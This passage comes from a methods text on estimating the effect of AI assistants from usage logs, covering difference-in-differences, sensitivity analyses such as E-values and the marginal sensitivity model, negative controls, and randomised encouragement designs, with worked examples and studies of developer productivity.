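The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for before and after adoption. Whether two groups changed by the same amount depends on whether the change is measured as a count or a percentage. The others gained two pull requests, which was a 17% increase. If adopters would also have grown by 17% without the assistant, they would have reached 23.3 instead of 22, and the estimated effect would be 2.7 instead of 4. The choice of scale matters more when the groups start further apart.

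The parallel trends assumption can hold despite some kinds of hidden selection. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out what must be true for it to hold under each reason an operator might have for adopting the assistant.

If operators adopt the assistant because of a fixed trait, such as ability or a liking for new tools, the trait may affect their level of output but not its growth. However, the output of an engineer who likes new tools may be rising anyway, and then the estimate of the assistant's effect includes that growth.

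If operators adopt the assistant because they expect to gain from it, this comparison is valid only if the size of the expected gain and the effort and expense of adopting are unrelated to how their work would have changed without the assistant. This condition could fail if engineers expect the most from the assistant when they are about to start a new project, which might change their work anyway.

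If operators adopt after an unusually good or bad month, that month's departure from normal must persist on average. It usually doesn't. An engineer who adopts after a month spent off sick will recover with or without the assistant. For reasons of this kind, Ghanem and colleagues give a simple approximation of the error:

error = −(share of any initial gap that would fade without the assistant) × (initial gap between adopters and others)

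If a fifth of the adopters' lead of eight pull requests would have faded without the assistant, the estimate of 4 is 1.6 too low. An engineer who adopts after a bad month starts with a deficit instead of a lead, and by the same reasoning part of that deficit would have faded anyway, so the estimate is too high.

For difference-in-differences to be valid whatever operators' reasons for using the assistant, each operator's unassisted output would have to change by exactly the same amount, which isn't true of pull requests. Ghanem and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" result. They also applied the method to a job-training programme whose effect had been reliably estimated by an experiment. Difference-in-differences alone gave an estimate far from the experiment's. Adjusting for recorded characteristics brought the estimate closer and narrowed the initial gap between the groups.

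### When operators start at different times

In most deployments, operators start using the assistant at different times over many months. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that if the starting dates are random, the standard estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. But operators usually choose their own dates. A further problem is that the effect may grow as they gain experience.

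Suppose two groups would each complete 10 pull requests a month without the assistant. The assistant adds two in a group's first month of use and four in its second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, starts in month 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Late group, starts in month 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

In month 2, the early group gains two pull requests and the late group gains none, so comparing them gives the correct effect of two. In month 3, both groups gain two. An analyst who uses the early group as a comparison for the late one finds no effect, because the early group is still improving with the assistant. A regression with fixed effects for group and month averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of one pull request, which is less than the true effect in any month.

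Newer methods use only operators who haven't started yet as the comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method groups operators by starting month, measures how each group's output changes from just before that month, and subtracts the change among operators who haven't started. It then averages the results across groups. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's imputation method fits operator and month effects to the rows from before adoption, uses them to predict what each adopter would have produced without the assistant, and averages the differences between actual and predicted output. In the example, neither method can estimate the effect in month 3, because everyone has started by then.

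Marcus and Sant'Anna (2020), in *The role of parallel trends in event study settings*, point out that such procedures rely on different versions of the parallel trends assumption and estimate different effects. Assuming parallel trends over more months makes the estimates more precise, but the assumption is more likely to be false.

Analysts often check parallel trends with an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each month before and after adoption. Estimates near zero before adoption show that adopters weren't already diverging from their colleagues, but they don't show what adopters would have done afterwards without the assistant. If an engineer starts a new project and a new assistant on the same day, the result is a flat line followed by a step, whether or not the assistant helps. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*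 (2025), analysts can't test parallel trends when everyone adopts at the same time, although staggered adoption dates allow partial tests of some versions of the assumption.

### Four estimates from one log

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

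The early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers before they adopted, so comparing users with non-users would have been useless. He and colleagues instead compared developers with their own earlier work, using 451 adopters and 113 developers with no recorded use. They estimated the effect of adoption in several ways, four of which appear below. The coefficients are in log points, so a coefficient of b means output is multiplied by eᵇ.

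| Method | What it compares | Coefficient | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer effects and one step at the mandate | A developer's months of use with her other months, allowing for a single company-wide change in June 2025 | +0.354 | 42% |
| Developer and calendar-month effects | The same, after subtracting changes shared with colleagues in each month, including colleagues who already use AI | +0.201 | 22% |
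| Callaway and Sant'Anna | Change since adoption with the change among colleagues who haven't adopted yet | +0.162, not significant | 18% |
| Borusyak imputation | Output after adoption with a prediction from developer and month effects | +0.132, p < 0.10 | 14% |

The first estimate is the easiest to reject. Output and AI use both rose steeply across the company in early 2026, well after the mandate. A single step in June 2025 can't capture the rise in output, so the regression attributes much of it to adoption. Adding an effect for each calendar month removes the part of the rise that all developers shared and lowers the estimate by over 40%.

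The next drop is harder to interpret, because removing early adopters from the comparison raised the estimate in the example with two groups but lowered it here. He and colleagues think that the last two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat the company-wide rise as a time trend instead of an effect of AI. But these methods subtract only the rise among developers who hadn't adopted AI. Subtracting that rise is a mistake only if AI also caused it, either through unrecorded use or because colleagues' use changed how everyone worked.

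There is some evidence of unrecorded use, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as created by AI. When He and colleagues counted the labels as use, the first estimate rose from +0.354 to +0.410. They don't give corresponding figures for the other three methods. Spillover is difficult to separate from other shared changes. *Causal Inference in Longitudinal Data under Unknown Interference* notes that, in general, fixed effects can't distinguish spillover from the influence of unrecorded factors without restrictions on the effects themselves.

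The definition of use may also explain part of the drop. The first two regressions count a month with no recorded use as unassisted, even if the developer adopted AI long before. A developer who is away for most of a month may record no use and complete few pull requests, which raises the estimated effect of AI. The last two methods don't use such months for comparison.

The difference between the second and third estimates could also be due to chance. A symmetric confidence interval centred on 0.162 that includes zero must extend to at least 0.324, so it also includes 0.201. All the estimates are positive, and He and colleagues say they are more certain of the effect's direction than of its size.

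In the event study, output was flat before adoption, then rose to 1.51 times its earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. The gain seems to build with practice, but the growth may include the company-wide rise, because the event study, like the first regression, models the mandate as a single step.

He and colleagues' preferred figure, 1.46 times, does adjust for calendar month. It combines a jump of about 12% at adoption with a gain that grows as a developer accumulates AI-written lines. They treat the growing gain as an association, because developers who ship more code also accumulate those lines faster.

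When He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three model releases from the effect of accumulated use, they added a false release in August 2025, when no new model came out, as a placebo test. Its estimated effect on output was −0.236 log points, as large as the effects estimated for some of the real releases. They concluded that the release estimates reflected calendar trends and declined to interpret them.

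### A comparison group built from non-users

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also used a placebo date in their study of command-line agents at Microsoft, but found no effect. Their main estimate covers engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026. To predict what these engineers would have produced without the tools, they randomly divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and found the combination of the groups' daily output that best matched the adopters' output over the previous 461 days. They then used that combination to predict the adopters' output over the next 115 days. Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

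For the placebo, they pretended the tools had arrived on October 6, 2025, and found a difference of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%). This check could have revealed whether adopters were already diverging from other engineers in the autumn, although it might have missed a drift of several percent. It couldn't reveal a change that began in January. For example, engineers who took up a new tool for a project they started after the holidays would look the same as everyone else in October.

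The increase was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A short burst of work in January therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but a project lasting several months could still explain some of it.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared engineers with themselves, using fixed effects for engineer and week. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50.1% more when they used them on five or more days. Unlike Heilman and colleagues, Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't hold coding time constant, so part of the increase probably comes from engineers coding on more days. Even with coding time held constant, Heilman and colleagues' highest estimate rose from 40.5% to 54% when they measured use in days instead of interactions.

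Engineers may also have lighter tasks in the weeks when they use a tool more, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues read the pattern as an association. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, and Claude Code users only 11.4% more, although outside reviewers generally preferred Claude Code at the time. One of the two explanations Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer is that engineers used the tools for different kinds of work. If so, the estimate for each tool partly reflects the kind of work it was used for.

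More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched AI users with similar developers, using data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. Releases increased far less. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

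### What negative controls can detect

A placebo date is one kind of placebo test. Another is a negative control, where the analyst repeats the analysis with a kind of use that can't affect the outcome or an outcome that the assistant can't affect.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for detecting bias with a negative control. The control must have no causal link to the other variable in the comparison, and it must have the same sources of bias as the variable it replaces. Nobody can verify the second condition, and few researchers defend it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the biases should be the same.

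Three of Heilman and colleagues' seven checks are of this kind, or close to it.

| Check | Result | Hidden selection it could detect | Hidden selection it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Teams and Outlook, in place of coding use | Close to zero, at most about +3% | Weeks in which an engineer uses more AI of every kind | Weeks with more code to write |
| Teammates' pull requests, in place of the engineer's own | About +1% to +2% | A deadline or release that affects the whole team | An easy or productive week for one engineer |
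| Use in the previous or following week, added to the regression | Near zero for the previous week, slightly negative for the following one | A productive spell that lasts several weeks | A task or mood that lasts only one week |

The first check would be more convincing if engineers tended to do more office work in the weeks when they coded more. An engineer who spends a week writing design documents may use Copilot in Word a lot and complete few pull requests. If she also uses more AI of every kind in her productive weeks, the two tendencies can cancel and leave an estimate near zero. Bots and colleagues warn about such opposing biases.

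The check on teammates works well for shared pressures, since a release that made everyone write more code should raise teammates' output too. But if a manager gives one engineer the simple tasks and her colleagues the difficult ones, her output will rise and theirs will fall, which could hide a smaller shared pressure.

Next week's use can't affect this week's output, so it is a valid negative control. Last week's use could affect it, for example if the engineer learned something from the assistant, so a positive result would have been ambiguous. The near-zero result suggests that little of the gain carries over into the next week, although a slow gain over several months might not show up.

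Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) explain in *Negative controls* that even when a large study finds almost no effect on the control, its main estimate may be substantially biased, because the hidden factor can affect the two outcomes to different degrees. For example, an unusually easy task might raise an engineer's own output by 40% but have almost no effect on her teammates' output.

Another check by Heilman and colleagues may point to hidden selection, although they present it as reassuring. They examined whether engineers complete more pull requests in heavy-use weeks because they spend less time reviewing colleagues' code. Engineers also gave more reviews in those weeks, which counts against a shift from reviewing to writing. But Copilot in the editor has no obvious way to increase reviews, and teammates were producing hardly any more code to review. The assistant may have freed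 time for reviewing within the same coding hours. Or engineers may simply have done more of everything in those weeks, which is one of the threats Heilman and colleagues say they can't rule out.

### Weeks that suit the assistant

An assistant with no effect could pass the three checks in the table. Suppose an engineer spends half her weeks building new features and the other half debugging old code. She codes for 20 hours every week and completes nine pull requests in each feature week and five in each debugging week, whether or not she uses the assistant. The assistant is more convenient for new code, so she uses it heavily in 80% of feature weeks and 20% of debugging weeks.

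Her heavy-use weeks average 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 pull requests, and her other weeks average 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, so the assistant appears to raise her output by 41%. Fixed effects would not remove this error, and neither would the control for coding time, because her coding time never changes.

The first check finds nothing if she uses Copilot in Word equally in both kinds of week, and the second finds nothing if her teammates' tasks vary independently of hers. If the two kinds of week follow each other at random, last week's and next week's use add no information about this week's output.

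Heilman and colleagues looked for differences in the work itself. The increase was largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, at 70% in the heaviest-use weeks, and it remained when they excluded changes to configuration and documentation. So engineers probably didn't just split their work into smaller pieces or make more configuration and documentation changes. But new features often involve many source files, so the engineer in the example could produce the same pattern.

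*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares pull requests for which developers chose Anthropic's Fable 5 model with other pull requests by the same developers. In a sample of 1,262 pull requests from 54 developers, those that named Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines, with an interval of −9% to +48%. This interval is too wide to show whether developers gave Fable 5 larger tasks, and the number of lines changed may itself depend on which model wrote them. A task description written before the developer chose a model would not be affected by that choice.

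## Measuring how much hidden selection would overturn the result

Negative controls can reveal some hidden selection, but they can't rule it out. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst calculates how strong hidden selection would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether selection that strong is plausible.

### Assuming nothing about selection

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski published work that considered the worst case for every outcome the data don't show. In the invented log, operators got 3,064 of the 4,000 assisted cases right. If they had also used the assistant on the other 6,000 cases, they might have got anywhere from none to all of those right, so the success rate with the assistant on every case lies between 30.6% and 90.6%. Operators got 5,040 of the 6,000 unassisted cases right. How they would have done without the assistant on the other 4,000 is unknown,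 so the success rate without it on every case lies between 50.4% and 90.4%. The average effect of the assistant is therefore between −59.8 points (30.6 − 90.4) and +40.2 points (90.6 − 50.4).

This range is 100 points wide, as it would be for any log with a yes-or-no outcome. The log records only one of each case's two potential outcomes, and changing the missing one from wrong to right moves the total effect by one case. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100, so the log halves the range. But the remaining range always includes zero, and neither more cases nor the difficulty label makes it narrower.

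If we assume the assistant never turns a right decision into a wrong one, the effect can't be negative and the range narrows to between 0 and 40.2. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response. It is a strong assumption, since an operator may drop a right answer for a wrong suggestion.

Monotone treatment selection assumes a direction for the difference between assisted and unassisted cases with the same difficulty label. One version assumes that the assisted cases would turn out no better than the unassisted ones if both groups used the assistant or if neither did. This could hold if operators take their doubtful cases to the assistant. The adjusted estimate of +5.2 is then a minimum, and the range is 5.2 to 40.2. The other version assumes that the assisted cases would turn out at least as well, perhaps because stronger operators use the assistant most. In that case +5.2 is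 a maximum, and adding the assumption that the assistant never does harm gives a range of 0 to 5.2. To use either version, an analyst must be able to tell whether doubt or skill matters more.

### Limiting how far a hidden factor can change the odds of use

Most analysts would accept some hidden selection, but not as much as Manski's bounds allow. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits it with one number, L. Among cases that look the same in the log, knowing the hidden factors may multiply or divide the odds of use by at most L. If L is 1, there is no hidden selection.

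For right-or-wrong outcomes, the bounds can be worked out by hand. Take one kind of case, and let p be the success rate with the assistant on the assisted cases. Let q be the rate operators would have achieved with it on the unassisted cases, which the log doesn't show. By Bayes' rule, if a hidden feature changes the odds of use by at most a factor of L, the share of assisted cases with that feature is at most L times the share of unassisted cases with it, and at least 1/L times. The same then holds for the share of cases that operators would get right with the assistant, so q lies between p/L and Lp. It also holds for the share they would get wrong, so 1 − q lies between (1 − p)/L and L(1 − p). Together, these give

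max[ p/L, 1 − L(1 − p) ] ≤ q ≤ min[ Lp, 1 − (1 − p)/L ]

The same formula bounds the success rate that assisted cases would have had without the assistant, with p as the success rate on unassisted cases. At L = 1.2, it gives these bounds for the four unseen rates in the invented log:

| Unseen success rate | Cases | Rate on similar cases in the log | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine unassisted cases, with the assistant | 4,800 | 92% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
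| Hard unassisted cases, with the assistant | 1,200 | 70% | 64.0% | 75.0% |
| Routine assisted cases, without the assistant | 1,200 | 90% | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| Hard assisted cases, without the assistant | 2,800 | 60% | 52.0% | 66.7% |

The effect is smallest when the rates with the assistant are at their lowest and the rates without it are at their highest. Adding the decisions the log does show gives 81.7% with the assistant and 80.1% without it, a difference of +1.6 points. The opposite combination gives a difference of +8.9 points. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of L and shows how far the rate of use on hard cases could vary around the logged 70%.

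| L | Possible rates of use on different hard cases | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +5.2 |
| 1.2 | 66% to 74% | +1.6 to +8.9 |
| 1.31 | 64% to 75% | 0.0 to +10.8 |
| 1.5 | 61% to 78% | −2.7 to +13.9 |
| 2 | 54% to 82% | −8.4 to +18.5 |
| 3.86 | 38% to 90% | −21.2 to +26.6 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −59.8 to +40.2 |

Hidden selection could account for the whole estimate at an L of about 1.31. That is weak selection, since operators would only have to use the assistant on 64% of some hard cases and 75% of others. The two hidden worlds that fit this log, in which operators used it on 50% of some hard cases and 90% of others, require an L of 3.86. The true effects in those worlds, −0.4 and +10.0, are well inside the range for that L. The effect could reach either end of the range only if a hidden factor fully determined whether a decision was right, and doubt and skill only make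 a right decision more or less likely.

*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) derives the narrowest bounds the model allows for outcomes of any type. It also shows that a popular earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya gives bounds that are too wide, even with unlimited data. That method lets each case's weight vary without requiring the weighted cases to match the mix in the log. At L = 1.2, it would give −0.5 to +10.8 points for the invented log, partly by letting the assisted routine cases stand for about 5,340 cases when the log contains 6,000. An analyst using it would wrongly conclude that an L of 1.2 is enough to explain the whole effect.

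These ranges don't include sampling error in the log's percentages. Dorn and Guo account for it with a bootstrap, which for a usage log should resample whole operators.

A weakness of the model is that L must cover every case. If operators used the assistant on 99% of some rare type of hard case, L would need to be at least 42, even if that type made up one case in a thousand and hardly affected the average. Chernozhukov and colleagues object to the model for this reason. The bias in an average effect depends on how much hidden factors change use on average, so a limit on the most extreme case assumes more than necessary.

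Gao and Yin apply the model to the related problem of deciding whether a human expert or an algorithm should handle a case. In their toy example with two treatments, the experts choose the first for 80% of one hidden type of patient and 20% of the other, which corresponds to an L of 4. With that limit, giving everyone the first treatment might achieve only 1.0 per patient, less than the experts' 1.2, so the method leaves the decisions with the experts. It also allows a different L for each expert, which would suit a log where some operators use the assistant by habit and others only when in doubt. But it doesn't estimate how advice changes a person's decisions.

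### The E-value of the mammography result

The marginal sensitivity model limits how much hidden factors can affect use and assumes the worst about how they affect outcomes. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, considers the strength of both relationships. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) defines it as the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, after adjusting for the recorded features, to explain away a result.

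Suppose some level of the hidden factor is at most a times as common in the treated group as in the untreated group, and that the outcome is at most b times as common at one level of the factor as at another. The hidden factor can then inflate the ratio of the two groups' outcome rates by at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b both equal to E, and the whole expression equal to the observed ratio RR, gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0. The solution is

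E = RR + √[ RR × (RR − 1) ]

In PRAIM, the German study in which radiologists chose when to read mammograms with AI, Eisemann and colleagues found a detection ratio of 1.176, with a lower confidence limit of 1.057. The E-values are 1.63 for the estimate and 1.30 for the limit. A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole gain if it was 1.63 times as common in the AI group and made detection 1.63 times as likely. If both ratios were 1.30, it could bring the lower confidence limit down to 1, which means no gain.

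The two associations don't have to be equal, though, and in mammography they almost certainly aren't. Radiologists find cancer far more often in suspicious images than in unremarkable ones. If a hidden sign of cancer made detection 100 times as likely, it would need to be only 1.18 times as common in the AI group to explain the estimate, and 1.06 times as common to explain the lower limit. Treating the E-value of 1.63 as the minimum selection needed would therefore make the result seem much more robust than it is.

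The AI's "normal" tag, which the study recorded, is one such factor. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer about 120 times as often in untagged examinations as in tagged ones, and untagged examinations were 1.15 times as common in the control group as in the AI group. By the formula, the tag could distort the detection ratio by at most 15%. Adjusting for the tag alone raises the ratio from 1.08 to 1.23, so the actual distortion was close to that maximum.

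However, the tag made AI look worse, and a hidden factor could explain away the gain only by making AI look better. Radiologists' stated reasons for switching viewers would also make AI look worse, because they would send suspicious images to the control group. The only recorded sign of selection in AI's favor is that the safety-net category was 1.12 times as common among untagged examinations in the AI group as in the control group. If that imbalance remained after adjusting for the radiologists, accounting for it could at most reduce the ratio from 1.176 to 1.05, though the confidence interval would then include no gain.

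When the outcome is common, the E-value depends on whether the analyst counts successes or errors. On the invented hard cases, success rises from 60% to 70%, a ratio of 1.17 with an E-value of 1.6. The same change reduces errors from 40% to 30%, a ratio of 1.33 with an E-value of 2.0. The two E-values are consistent because a factor that raises success by a third, from 60% to 80%, also halves the error rate. But reporting only the larger one makes the result seem more robust. For outcomes with a frequency of 15% or more, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* suggests using the square root of the odds ratio, which gives an E-value of 1.8 here either way.

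### The dispute over E-values

Critics point out that the E-value is just the observed ratio on another scale and contains no information about which hidden factors exist or how common they are. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that it adds no information, but reply that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They compare two hypothetical studies that both find a ratio of 1.18, one with an interval of 1.04 to 1.33 and the other with 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would treat them much the same, but the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49. Associations of 1.5 with both treatment and outcome are considerably rarer than associations of 1.24.

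Other critics disagree about whether E-values make readers too confident in a result or too doubtful of it. John Ioannidis and colleagues worry that a high E-value can falsely reassure readers, because dozens of weak hidden factors could together reach it. Richard MacLehose and colleagues, who worry about false alarm, call calculating E-values for unsuspected factors "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia".

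Sjölander and Greenland (2022) argue in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that both criticisms are right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether those who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to get a psychiatric diagnosis. After adjusting for all 14 recorded confounders, they got a ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the true value. They then pretended that some of the confounders were hidden.

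With all 14 confounders hidden, the ratio was 1.24, so the bias was only 7%. The E-value was 1.79, but the hidden confounders' associations, as the E-value defines them, were 9.9 with painkiller use and 261 with diagnosis. An analyst who knew those figures could have concluded only that the true ratio was at least 0.13, a minimum too low to be useful. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced the bias to under 1%, but the guaranteed minimum was still only 0.70. That minimum exceeded 1 only once the model included 11 of the 14 confounders.

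The associations are so large because the formula compares the most extreme combinations of hidden factors, however rare those combinations are. A usage log has the same problem. An operator's choice to use the assistant may depend on doubt, fatigue, deadlines and the wording of the case, and a tired operator with an obscure case just before a deadline may be many times as likely to make a mistake as a rested operator with a clear case. The E-value of an estimate from the log will then be much smaller than the associations in its definition, even if such combinations are too rare to cause much bias.

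VanderWeele and colleagues had already suggested a response, which is to imagine grouping the hidden factor into a few broad levels that would remove nearly all the bias. In one of their examples, a hidden factor with unlimited values has an infinite association with treatment. Grouped into five levels, it has associations of 2.17 and 1.55, which allow a bias of at most 23%, compared with an actual bias of 5%. Sjölander and Greenland accept the logic but doubt that researchers can guess associations for an imaginary grouping of something they never measured.

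The two sides also disagree about what to do when very strong hidden factors are plausible. VanderWeele and colleagues say that if hidden factors could raise the outcome fivefold, it may be time to find better data. Sjölander and Greenland think that would discard many studies that have little bias. Both sides agree that the E-value works best when there is a single known factor that the study couldn't measure, so it suits a log whose only important gap is operators' confidence better than one that lacks half a dozen important columns.

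In practice, researchers rarely change their conclusions because of an E-value. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values, and only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened a main conclusion. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, respond that researchers should always report the E-value for the confidence limit too, which 33 of the 87 papers left out. They also ask researchers to name the hidden factors they have in mind and compare the E-value with measured associations.

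### Robustness values

An E-value depends on the most extreme levels of a hidden factor. The robustness value, which Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, introduced for regression, depends on how much of the overall variation the factor explains, so rare extremes count for less. Chernozhukov and colleagues extend it to average effects estimated with machine learning. Their limit on the bias is

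largest bias = S × √[ R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D) ]

R_Y is the share of the remaining variation in results that the hidden factor explains. R_D is its counterpart for use. For the average effect, R_D is the share of the variation in the correct inverse propensity weights that comes from the hidden factor. The analyst can calculate S from the log as the square root of the product of the unexplained variance of the results and the average squared weight. Columns that predict results make S smaller, and columns that predict use make it larger.

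The robustness value is the level that R_Y and R_D must both reach before the bias could cancel the estimate. In the invented log, S is 89 points, so a bias of 5.2 points gives a robustness value of 5.7%. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to about 4%, or to about 2% if 50 operators handled the cases and the standard error is 1.9 points.

A hidden factor that explains less than 5.7% of the remaining variation in both assistant use and results can't have produced the whole estimate, but one that is below 5.7% for only one of them might have. In the hidden world where stronger operators use the assistant most and the true effect is −0.4, skill explains only 4.7% of the remaining variation in results but 16.5% of the remaining variation in use. By the formula, such a factor could bias the estimate by up to 8.5 points, and the actual bias was 5.6.

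Chernozhukov and colleagues demonstrate the method on 401(k) plans, which are retirement accounts that some American employers offer. Eligible households had $19,559 more in financial assets than others, or about $8,000 to $9,000 more after adjusting for income, age and other features. The robustness values, allowing for sampling error, were 4.5% and 5.4%, depending on the model. The main worry was that employers offering the plans differ in other ways, such as how generously they match their workers' contributions. The researchers reasoned from the usual limits on matching that hidden differences between employers might explain 4% of the remaining variation in assets, and they assumed that these differences explain about 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. Both figures are below the robustness values. In the model with the higher robustness value, hidden differences of this size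 would bias the estimate by at most about $4,200, and the lower confidence limit for the effect would be about $2,500.

### Comparing hidden factors with logged ones

Few analysts can infer the strength of a hidden factor from the rules of a benefit scheme. Analysts more often ask whether the hidden factor could be as strong as one recorded in the log.

In the invented example, difficulty is the only logged feature. It explains 26% of the variation in whether operators used the assistant, and 8.3% of the variation in results among cases with the same choice of assistance. A hidden factor half as strong on both measures could bias the estimate by up to 7.1 points, which is more than the estimate of 5.2. In the marginal sensitivity model, an analyst without the difficulty label would need an L of 3.5 to allow for difficulty, and an L of 1.31 is enough to explain the estimate. So the finding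 that the assistant helps depends on hidden factors being much weaker than difficulty. They may be, but operators' doubts and skills might easily matter half as much as difficulty does.

This comparison can mislead because organisations log what is easy to record. If a log contains only the office and the day of the week, a result can withstand a hidden factor three times as strong as either and still be fragile. The best benchmark is a column that resembles the hidden factor, such as difficulty if the hidden factor is doubt, or past accuracy if it is skill.

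Logged columns may also be related to the hidden factor. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) cites work showing that some older methods of comparison can then give the wrong answer about robustness. For example, if operators also tend to feel unsure about hard cases, some of the difficulty label's apparent strength is due to doubt. Once the analyst adjusts for difficulty, only the part of doubt unrelated to it can still cause bias, so a benchmark taken from the raw label may overstate the danger. VanderWeele and Mathur add that a column's association with the outcome can change with the other columns in the model and with the population.

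An organisation can partly avoid these problems by measuring the hidden factor for a while. It could ask a random group of operators to rate their confidence before they choose whether to use the assistant, then check how much use varies with confidence among hard cases. Suppose they used it on 60% of the hard cases they felt sure of and 80% of the others, and the two kinds of case were equally common. L would then have to be at least 1.7, and the bounds at that value include zero. But the ratings would also show whether operators did worse alone on the cases they felt unsure of. If they did, their greater use of the assistant on those cases would make it look less useful than it is.

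## Using differences in access that operators did not choose

A sensitivity analysis shows how little hidden selection could produce the invented log's gain of 5.2 points, but not whether any such selection occurred. To find out, an organisation needs instances where something unrelated to the case or the operator changed whether the operator used the assistant. It can create them with a random draw or look for them in its past, for example when some teams got licences before others.

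### A random prompt

Suppose the organisation shows a message on a random half of its cases, suggesting that the operator try the assistant. Operators can ignore it. This is an encouragement design, and economists call the message an instrumental variable. Without the message, operators use the assistant on 40% of cases and get 81.0% of all cases right, as in the log. With the message, they use it on 55% and get 82.2% of all cases right.

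Comparing assisted with unassisted cases would bring hidden selection back, so the analyst compares all prompted cases with all unprompted ones. The message raised accuracy by 1.2 points, but it changed the operator's choice on only 15% of cases. If it made no difference to the others, the whole gain came from that 15%, and the effect on those cases is 1.2 / 0.15 = 8.0 points. With Z as 1 for prompted cases and 0 for the rest, the general formula is

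effect = [E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(A | Z = 1) − E(A | Z = 0)]

Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 for which cases this ratio measures the assistant's effect. Each case belongs to one of four types, depending on whether the operator would use the assistant with the message and whether they would use it without the message.

| The operator would use the assistant | Share of cases | What the message changes |
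|---|---|---|
| Either way | 40% | Nothing |
| Only with the message ("compliers") | 15% | Y(0) becomes Y(1) |
| Neither way | 45% | Nothing |
| Only without the message ("defiers") | Assumed to be 0% | Y(1) becomes Y(0) |

The ratio equals the average effect on compliers under four conditions:

- Relevance: the message changes how often operators use the assistant.
- Independence: whether a case gets the message is unrelated to its potential outcomes and to what the operator would choose.
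- Exclusion: the message affects results only by changing use.
- No defiers: the message never puts an operator off using the assistant.

Relevance is easy to check. With 5,000 cases in each group, the 15-point rise in use has a standard error of about 1 point. If use had risen by only 2 points, the analyst would divide the difference in accuracy by 0.02, which multiplies any chance difference by 50.

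The random draw guarantees independence as long as the analyst keeps every case in the group it was assigned to. Dropping the cases where operators ignored the message would undo the randomisation.

Exclusion is the condition most likely to fail. A message that reads "This case looks difficult. Try the assistant?" may also make the operator more careful. If that alone raised accuracy by 0.3 points, only 0.9 points would come from use, and the true effect on compliers would be 6.0 instead of 8.0. The organisation could guard against this by showing a neutral message of the same length on the other cases.

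Defiers can push the estimate outside the range of the real effects. Suppose a message persuades operators to use the assistant on 20% of cases, where it adds 7 points of accuracy, but irritates them into working alone on another 5%, where the assistant would have added 4. Use rises by 15 percentage points and accuracy rises by 0.2 × 7 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 points. The estimate is therefore 1.2 / 0.15 = 8.0 points, more than the gain in either group.

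### Whose effect, and how many cases it takes

The figure of 8.0 is the right one for deciding whether to show everyone the message. But it doesn't cover the 40% of cases in which operators would use the assistant even without the message, and those are the cases that matter when deciding whether to withdraw the assistant.

An analyst can't identify the individual cases in which the message led operators to use the assistant, but can work out the mix of those cases from the rise in use within each kind. If the message raised use by 15 points on both routine and hard cases, the cases it affected have the same mix as the whole log, and the adjusted log predicts a gain of 5.2 points for them.

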